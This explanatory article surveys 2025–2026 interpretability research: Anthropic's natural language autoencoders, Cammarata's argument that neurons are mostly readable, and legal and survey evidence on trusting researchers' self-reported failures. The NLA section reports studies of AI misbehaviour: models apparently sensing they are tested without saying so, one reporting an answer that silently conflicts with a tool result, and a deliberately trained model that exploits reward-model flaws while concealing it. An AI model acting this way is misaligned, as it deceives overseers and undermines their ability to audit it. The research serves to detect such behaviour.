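The best documented of Anthropic's text tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced on 7 May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Subhash Kantamneni had led the 2025 study that found little benefit from SAEs in probing. Sam Marks, the senior author of the NLA paper, had publicly debated DeepMind's results.

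An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of latents, which someone then has to interpret. An NLA rewrites it as a short text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers take an activation from the target model and scale it to a length of 1.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in its prompt, in the place of an ordinary token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
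3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its error smaller. It also rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small error, using reinforcement learning.

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser generates two descriptions. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the first, a squared error of 0.08, and (1, 0) from the second, a squared error of 0.80. Training makes lower-error descriptions like the first more likely.

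The team measured quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstruction score does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text while their scores improved. The team prevented this by first training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The team had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and acknowledged that this introduces unknown biases. The NLA's descriptions sound like a model's thoughts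 partly because it was trained on these summaries.

A verbaliser might still encode information in its choice of words that only the reconstructor can read. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes should have greatly reduced the reconstructor's accuracy if it relied on such a code, but they reduced it only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

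### What the tool found

The most convincing case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They could check this without the NLA, and they found such data.

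In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. It took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness if the NLA description of any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reported shares of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a well-known set of programming problems,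 and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

A conversation counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so the measure is sensitive to small error rates. If the NLA wrongly referred to a test in 1% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, about 39% of conversations would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations shows that the actual error rate there is far lower. The measure also changed as expected when the team made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that the percentages are useful only for comparison, and that 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

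One unfavorable result came from a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, in which the NLA detected less evaluation awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning. The NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even next to the words in which the model expressed its suspicion. The text of the public announcement uses this test as its main example of hidden suspicion but leaves out the result.

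### An audit that SAEs did not help with

The team then tested whether NLAs could help uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model was then trained to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws.

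In earlier versions of this game, auditors had succeeded with SAEs, but only when the SAE's training data included the invented documents. DeepMind's team had criticised this in its December 2025 post because some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text only. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea behind it, and it did not reliably help the auditor under any conditions. According to Anthropic, an auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without an NLA.

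The comparison favors the NLA, which starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contain what that model learned from the documents. An SAE lacks this advantage. The team defended the setup as realistic, since a company auditing its own model could do the same. They also added a clause to the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. They finalized the rules before scoring all the runs, but the clause probably helped the NLA more than methods that search training data.

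The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. It revealed the key idea when the team trained it on activations from just before the middle of the model, but not when the team used a later layer. Auditors who could search the text from the model's early training did well without an NLA and no better with one. Anthropic announced that NLAs succeeded at this test, which is true compared with the alternatives, but auditors without the training data still failed at least 85% of the time.

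### Faults in the descriptions

Anthropic called false statements the most important limitation of NLAs. In one case, the NLA wrongly described a poem about a carrot and a rabbit as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers checked descriptions against the original text and found that false claims were common and that their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for repeated themes.

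People want an NLA to describe what the model was thinking, but researchers can check only its statements about a text. The team's rules for spotting errors come entirely from claims it could check, so they may not work as well for claims about the model's thinking. A verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might also infer things from an activation that the target model never inferred. This is less of a concern with linear probes, which do much less processing of their own.

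The opposite error can also occur, when a model holds information that it can't put into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

Computation is a more immediate limit. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to generate, whereas a linear probe needs only a multiplication and a sum. Describing every token therefore becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

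The team also tested NLAs as a starting point for a tool that answers researchers' questions about activations, a task that *LatentQA* had introduced with labelled examples. It trained NLAs further on this task and compared them with models that had first learned to reproduce the words just before an activation. This much simpler preparation often worked as well and took less computing power, and more NLA training didn't always help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that an NLA was not currently the most practical starting point. They published this in the paper that introduced NLAs, whereas a comparable test of SAEs had taken a year to appear.

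### Descriptions that researchers can check

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, November 2026) proposed a way to avoid the problem of false statements. Feng's tool takes a direction in the residual stream and writes example texts that should activate it strongly. Anyone can check an example by running the target model on it and measuring the activation. The tool found activating texts for 89% of SAE latents it had not seen in training, and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as NLAs did.

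This check confirms that the text activates the direction, but someone still has to work out why. Anthropic's team had faced the same problem when it rated neurons by the passages that activated them most.

Anthropic was also improving a faster readout tool called the Jacobian lens, which uses a fixed linear calculation at each layer to list concepts the model represents there. The original version averaged over many text positions with equal weight, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the average. In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey published a version that mostly discards the noisy positions, and reported that it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

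### Sparse autoencoders after the change

Research on SAEs continued at both laboratories. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after its December 2025 post. At Anthropic, a May 2026 update examined how a feature's connections to later parts of a model could predict whether the feature would steer the model's behaviour, which addressed the earlier finding that interpretable latents often steer poorly. A June 2026 update introduced SAEs that work on averages over a whole conversational turn, and still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

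Researchers also used SAEs to check the newer tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions with the SAE latents active at the same point and generally found strong agreement, although the descriptions were often more specific. The attribution graph supporting their account of the rigged calculation was also built from SAE latents.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) still listed SAEs and transcoders among the main foundations of current interpretability tools, along with directions in the residual stream and models that describe activations in words. Few tools used individual neurons, and Shone and Dunlap argued that researchers had abandoned them too quickly.

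## October 2026: a co-author rejects his own evidence for superposition

In mid-October 2026, about five weeks before Shone and Dunlap made their case for neurons, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire withdrew part of the evidence that had led researchers to abandon neurons. He had co-written "Zoom In" (2020), the paper that introduced superposition with an example from an image classifier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that he now thinks he and his co-authors misread that example. The 26,000-word essay, which he presents as a working hypothesis, also makes a much broader claim, that researchers can already understand most neurons in modern models without untangling them first.

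### The car among the dogs

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, when they found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cars and dogs have little in common, so they concluded that the network had too few neurons and had stored the car signal where there was room, so that later neurons could recover it.

In an invented example, three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog. A picture of a dog makes one of them fire at up to 4, and a car makes all three fire at 2. A later neuron that adds the three values and subtracts 5 will fire at 1 for a car and stay silent for a single dog. The network has stored four concepts in three neurons, which works as long as the concepts seldom appear in the same picture.

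The explanation depends on that later neuron, but Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". If so, the network was not storing a hidden representation of a car. He adds that this was the only such circuit the paper showed and the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published another.

The dog neurons also seem to have been mislabeled. 高 (2026) reported in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the circuit and switch off parts of it. The team concluded that the neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, which is why a car seen from the front activates them. The signal then goes on to later circuits for cars and for dogs.

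Researchers had identified such neurons partly by generating the image that activated them most. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the procedure tended to drift towards dogs and stay there. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network as real images do, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron.

The team applied the same methods to the best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to flames and jets of water from fireboats, while round objects suppress it. The responses to flames and water jets are useful evidence because nobody would expect them from a neuron for cats and cars.

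### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata accepts that many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. He attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training, and then to things related to those. One neuron that began as a detector for "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

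Under superposition, features share a neuron because they don't interfere, so researchers who know one feature can infer almost nothing about the rest. If Cammarata is right, they can instead follow the chain to work out why a neuron responds to each thing.

With enough intermediate steps, though, a person can connect almost any two concepts, so watching a neuron during training is a better test than finding a chain afterwards. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they expanded to reasonable neighbouring concepts. Even if recursive generalisation links the triggers of the "iy" neuron, an observer who sees only that the neuron is active still can't tell which trigger was in the text.

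### Retrained image models

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easily interpretable.

His tools had also improved, but that can't be the whole explanation, because he reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. He therefore blames the mess mainly on faults in the old design.

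He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had broader neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If a network makes single neurons respond to unrelated things when it has too few neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret, but they were not.

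Leiphone's 高 describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut a curve-detecting layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons remained readable. One had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

These results are a problem for the view that InceptionV1 lacked capacity. The ten-neuron experiment is a weaker test of superposition in general, because Anthropic's toy networks overlapped features only when the features were rare. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis might also predict a few broad, readable neurons for them.

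### From 1.7% to 90%

The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can have strongly positive or negative activations, and the team counted each sign, or pole, separately. The team estimates that roughly 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor offshoots, and that about 7% do two related things. It can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

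In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and measure different things. The OpenAI project scored an explanation by how well it predicted a neuron's activations. The Qwen audit applied the easier test of whether the things that activate a pole belong together.

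One neuron in the essay fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. In the audit, that can count as one function with related responses. An explanation that mentioned only the Titanic would probably have scored lower in 2023 because it missed the weaker activations.

Counting poles separately also raises the figure. A neuron that fired at +5 for cookery and −5 for tax law would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles pass and failures are independent, both poles pass in about 81% of neurons.

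Cammarata discusses much of this in a footnote. The share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on how many weak activations the team counts and on what it considers "one thing". Counting only strong activations, he puts it closer to 97%, though from small samples. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One of them assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata had cut the overall figure from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

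The emphasis on strong activations is open to the same objection that Anthropic's team raised in 2023 to its own early neuron ratings. Cammarata needs a reason to think the weaker activations don't matter much.

### Do the weak activations matter?

On 10 November Goodfire published a companion paper that addressed this directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

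This supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations, but 2.9% is not obviously a small loss. OpenAI's test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4 had shown that a good-looking score can hide a large drop in capability.

The companion paper also tested descriptions of neurons that AI agents had written:

- A second model used a description to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
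- Predicting a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of what was repairable.
- The descriptions were good enough to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most informative of these figures because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses. The first test is easy because it uses random text, which even a description that is much too broad will seldom match.

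Tigges and colleagues made a more cautious claim than the essay's title suggests. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, and they accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The model's weights are public, so outsiders could check the work quickly. Eighteen days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

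Goodfire's own result also looked less sparse when all the active neurons were counted. The team had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts, but had left untouched a shared expert that is always on. Including that expert, it had kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same limit, so the basic finding of sparsity still held. The post did not test the 90% estimate, although its authors planned to.

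A model can therefore have mostly readable neurons and still be very hard to explain. A researcher with a correct description of every neuron would still have to work out how 286,000 of them combined to produce one token.

The choice of text is another weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and suggested harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposed a simple test of whether people learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. The request for harder text was reasonable, because Anthropic's circuit tracing had worked on ordinary prompts but failed on a deliberately scrambled one. According to Shone and Dunlap, researchers gave up on neurons partly because explanations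 of what neurons do changed with the dataset.

### What this means for superposition and SAEs

The retraction removes an influential example, but other arguments for superposition don't depend on it. Toy networks still learn to overlap their features, and a large model might do so outside its neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it in MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, superposition could be important in transformers even if researchers found every neuron readable.

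How far this counts against SAEs also depends on what they were trained on. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained SAEs on neuron activations, partly because the neurons were hard to read. If neurons are readable after all, such an SAE adds a second model, with its own errors, between the researcher and the network. Cammarata's team also found that SAE latents responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons' range, according to Leiphone. But the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet read the residual stream, which has no neurons to study instead.

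Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

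*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that readable neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than this kind of baseline at Google DeepMind in March 2025. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing labels or extra training.

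### Reactions and interests

Some of the first reactions were ecstatic. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, recounts less favorable reactions from other specialists. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

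It is hard to know how anyone would measure Hilton's percentage. It doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, since Hilton's figure concerns how a whole model works and Cammarata's concerns whether single neurons have a recognisable function. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata now rejects the original interpretation of the circuit he discovered with Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Olah does not appear to have replied publicly.

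Cammarata gave up a well-known result of his own, but at the same time announced good news for his employer, Goodfire, which sells interpretability. The essay also departs from Goodfire's earlier work. The company's *understanding and steering llama 3* was built on an SAE, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* presented using SAEs to resolve superposition as one of Goodfire's breakthroughs. The new direction has also attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

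## What makes a team's negative report about its own method credible

Nick Cammarata's essay both rejected one of his best-known results and announced good news for his employer. Readers who believe the rejection because it was embarrassing may be tempted to believe the good news too. Whether they should depends on why an embarrassing statement is more credible, a question lawyers have had to settle for practical reasons.

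### Statements against interest

American courts generally refuse hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception when the person who made the statement can't testify and the statement was so harmful to their property, money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. According to the drafters' notes, printed with the rule in the U.S. Code (2013), people don't make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

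According to the notes, this reasoning can also fail when a suspect in custody admits guilt and names an accomplice, because the suspect may be trying to win favour with the authorities. The same words said to an acquaintance would easily qualify. So the admission has to harm the speaker's interests, and the speaker must not expect to gain more from it in some other way.

The drafters disagreed about what kind of harm is enough. The Supreme Court's proposal included statements that expose a person to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, but a House committee removed them because it thought they lacked sufficient guarantees of reliability. New Jersey's version of the rule, as published by the New Jersey Courts, counts harm to a person's social interest. Researchers who report that their own method failed mostly risk embarrassment, which is the kind of harm in dispute.

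A hypothetical example shows why it matters both what a team loses and what it gains by reporting a failure. Suppose teams whose method has failed say so publicly 30% of the time, while teams whose method works report a failure only 1% of the time, because doing so would embarrass them and gain them nothing.

strength of the evidence = P(report | method failed) / P(report | method works) = 0.30 / 0.01 = 30

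A reader who had thought the method as likely to fail as to succeed should now be about 97% confident that it failed. But if teams with a working method sometimes want an excuse to drop it, they might report a failure 10% of the time. A negative report would then be only three times as likely when the method failed as when it worked, and the reader's confidence should fall to 75%.

An admission also doesn't make the claims around it more credible. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the confession of Reginald Harris, whom police had caught with 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted carrying the drugs but said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court ruled that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks in a confession that damage the speaker. It observed that combining false statements with true ones is a very effective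 way to lie, particularly when the true ones persuade because they damage the speaker. Harris had mixed the two, and later retracted part of his first account.

An honest admission can still be mistaken. People who make statements against their own interests have probably checked them, but they can still misread an experiment. In February 2024 Anthropic reported that a new sparsity penalty had failed, but its own results overturned this conclusion within six months.

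### How scientists judge colleagues who admit error

The legal argument holds only if admissions hurt the people who make them. Several studies have tested this, mostly among psychologists, who have long disagreed publicly about results that other laboratories could not reproduce.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had run two large replications of a study and found no effect. About half imagined that the study was their own, and the others that it was a colleague's. In the scenario, the original author then either conceded online that the effect was probably wrong or insisted that it was real. Participants answered 15 questions about the author's reputation, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1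 (best) to 5 (worst).

| Whose study failed | Author admits error | Author insists |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |

Scientists thought better of a colleague who admitted an error. When they imagined being the author, they expected a much worse reputation whether or not they admitted the error, and thought admitting it would make almost no difference.

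Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited many of their participants through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented. They also had no condition without a failed replication, so the scores don't show how much damage the failure itself did. The more important limit for judging laboratories is that in their study someone else had already exposed the problem, so the author could only concede or resist, while a team that finds a fault in its own method can also keep quiet.

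Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) came closer to that situation in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*. They told 4,786 American adults about a researcher who had published an interesting result, and asked them to rate the researcher's ability and ethics. Participants then rated the researcher again for several possible sequels. The changes below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

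| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher never followed it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure improved the ethics rating more than an independent confirmation did. Smaller samples of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, although the researchers were more forgiving of someone who moved on.

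These participants knew about the failure that the researcher had dismissed. Real readers don't know about a failure that was never reported, so a researcher who says nothing avoids the penalty in the third row. The researchers in the study also saw a gap between what they admired and what the profession rewards. By a wide margin, they expected a scientist with exciting but uncertain results to have a better chance of getting and keeping a job than one with boring but certain results.

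*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) is more cautious about such findings and suggests that researchers' fears may be partly justified. In the study by Ebersole and colleagues, the ratings fell when someone else failed to repeat the result, but recovered if the original researcher responded well.

The general public seems to expect some self-criticism from researchers. In two studies with 702 participants, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021, *No harm in being self-corrective*) found that people trusted researchers more when those researchers criticised their own work. The second study suggested that much of the difference came from distrust of researchers who offered no self-criticism, so admitting flaws may mainly prevent a loss of trust.

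### What happens to citations

All of these studies used imaginary cases, but Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, looked at what scientists actually did after a journal withdrew a paper. Of 1,423 retractions in a large citation database, 312 (21.9%) had been reported by the authors themselves. The team wanted to know whether a retraction also damaged the authors' earlier, unretracted papers. It matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at a similar rate, and compared their citations after the retraction.

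When someone other than the authors reported the problem, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.7% a year in the first two years and by 12.5% a year after five years or more. When the authors reported it themselves, there was no significant fall, so self-reporting seemed to protect their earlier work. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations in both cases.

After a retraction that others had prompted, each earlier paper lost only 0.091 citations a year on average. But authors had about 26 earlier papers, so together these lost about 2.4 citations a year, compared with 2.9 for the retracted paper.

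Lu and colleagues acknowledged that researchers may be more likely to report their own errors when those errors are innocent or easily explained. Their peers might have forgiven such errors no matter who reported them, so the study shows that self-reporting is correlated with a lighter penalty, but not that it causes one.

Retraction is also an unusually strong signal. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half over the following years, and noted that a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any.

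### How many researchers keep their doubts private

Even if admitting mistakes does scientists little harm, *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) found that they don't do it often. The project invited psychologists to explain publicly how mistakes they took responsibility for had made them lose confidence in one of their own published findings. Its website had about 4,700 page views and the public comments were overwhelmingly positive, but only six statements arrived in the first round. After an early draft of the paper appeared online, the total reached 13.

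The statements show why insiders deserve attention even when an admission does them no harm. Stefan Schmukle had reported a correlation between the relative length of two fingers in men and their scores on a test of how they saw their own gender. The study used two versions of the test and two ways of measuring fingers, and only one of the four combinations gave a significant result. If the four had been independent, chance alone would have produced at least one such result about 19% of the time. The paper reported only the significant combination, so no reader could have known about the other three.

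Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those losses of confidence were on the public record. The sample was not representative, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Among people who stayed silent about losing confidence in a finding, 68% said they did not feel sure enough to announce it, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and only 24% worried about how others would see the loss of confidence. This suggests that people tend to publish the doubts they are surest about, which is another reason to take those doubts seriously.

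### From university psychologists to company laboratories

The reputation studies probably apply fairly well to individual researchers at AI companies, who also care what their peers think. They provide little evidence about the companies, which can decide what their staff publish and have customers, investors and regulators to consider. The harm from admitting a method's faults also varies a great deal between companies. Google gives its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) away, so it lost no sales by reporting their faults, whereas Goodfire sells interpretability and would have more to lose from a similar report.

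The citation results don't apply well to interpretability, because teams rarely retract anything. They usually add a limitation or report that a method did worse than an alternative, and the original paper stays up. This is closer to a failed replication than to a retraction, so the paper probably loses few citations, whoever reports the problem.

The point about inside knowledge carries over best to AI, and may be stronger there. Only Anthropic could have found the bug in its own ghost grads code, and only OpenAI could work out how much of GPT-4's training was in effect lost through its SAE. The 17% figure can't be applied to interpretability researchers, because nobody has surveyed them in this way.

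The legal argument depends on the harm people expect when they speak, and scientists seem to expect more damage from a failure than their colleagues would inflict. But admitting a failure often improves a researcher's standing, and teams that see this happen will learn to expect it. Embarrassment alone is therefore a fairly weak guarantee that a negative report is sound, much as the House committee thought, and readers need other signs.

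### Six things to check

- **A prediction stated beforehand.** A team that has committed itself to an expectation can't choose afterwards what counts as failure.
- **A strong baseline.** Losing to a simple method that people would really use is informative. Falling short of perfection is much less so.
- **Effort to make the method win.** In a favourable report, the usual temptation is to neglect the baseline. A team that wants to abandon a method can neglect the method instead.
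- **Open models and data.** If outsiders can repeat the test, they have less need to trust the team.
- **Agreement from independent groups.** Courts have come round to something similar. The amended text of *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* requires judges in criminal cases to consider any evidence that supports or undermines a confession, as well as the circumstances in which the person made it.
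- **A visible change in conduct.** A team that believes its method has failed should work differently afterwards.

The table applies these checks to the negative part of each disclosure only. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the matter.

| Disclosure | Prediction | Baseline | Effort | Open | Independent | Conduct | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SoLU, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | The person checking for hidden features knew which examples were which |
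| Redwood on causal scrubbing, 2022–24 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Two very small models |
| DeepMind on factual recall, 2023 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some failed experiments left out |
| Anthropic on ghost grads, 2024 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Training process kept changing |
| OpenAI on its GPT-4 SAE, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Only OpenAI could calculate the figure |
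| Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only one layer tested |
| Smith and colleagues on SAEs, March 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Internal data in the decisive test |
| Anthropic on circuit tracing, March 2025 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | "Satisfying" insight left undefined |
| DeepMind's change of agenda, December 2025 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly | Yes | Main example is one closed model |
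| Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Error checks cover only claims about the text |
| Cammarata on the car circuit, October 2026 | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Arrived with good news for his employer |
| Anthropic's change of agenda, December 2026 | No | No | Unclear | No | Partly | Yes | Other reasons would justify the same change |

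No disclosure gets a plain "yes" for its prediction. Several teams described what they had expected, but they published the expectation together with the result, so readers have to take their word for it. Redwood's test of induction heads comes closest, because some of Anthropic's researchers guessed the score before they heard it. A team could make its prediction verifiable with almost no effort by posting it, dated, before running the experiment.

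Kantamneni and colleagues' report is the most credible. They had hoped SAEs would win, tested them against five standard classifiers on public models, and withdrew their own earlier, more favourable conclusion. Smith and colleagues come close, since they retrained their SAEs to make the comparison fairer. Their main weakness is that some of the out-of-distribution prompts came from an internal Google dataset, so outsiders can rebuild most of the experiment from public models and prompts but can't fully reproduce the out-of-distribution test. That test decided the result, because SAE classifiers that combined about 20 latents fell clearly behind the linear probe only on the out-of-distribution prompts.

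An admission with a low score can still be true. OpenAI's estimate fails three of the six checks, but the company had little reason to invent a figure so much worse than the one from the usual measure. Anthropic's estimate that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts is credible for the same reason. But both numbers are rough, and nobody else can reproduce them.

Nearly every team changed direction after its negative result, so checking for such a change does little to separate strong reports from weak ones. The change is also ambiguous evidence, since a team may change direction for reasons unrelated to the result.

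### Failures that nobody sees

Researchers tend to publish their successes and not their failures, which is known as publication bias. The interpretability literature surely has gaps as a result. For example, DeepMind's team left failed toy-network experiments out of its account of factual recall.

This does not make the published failures less believable. In the earlier example, 30% of teams with a failed method and 1% of teams with a working one reported a failure. If companies blocked nine out of ten of these reports at random, the shares would fall to 3% and 0.1%, but their ratio would still be 30.

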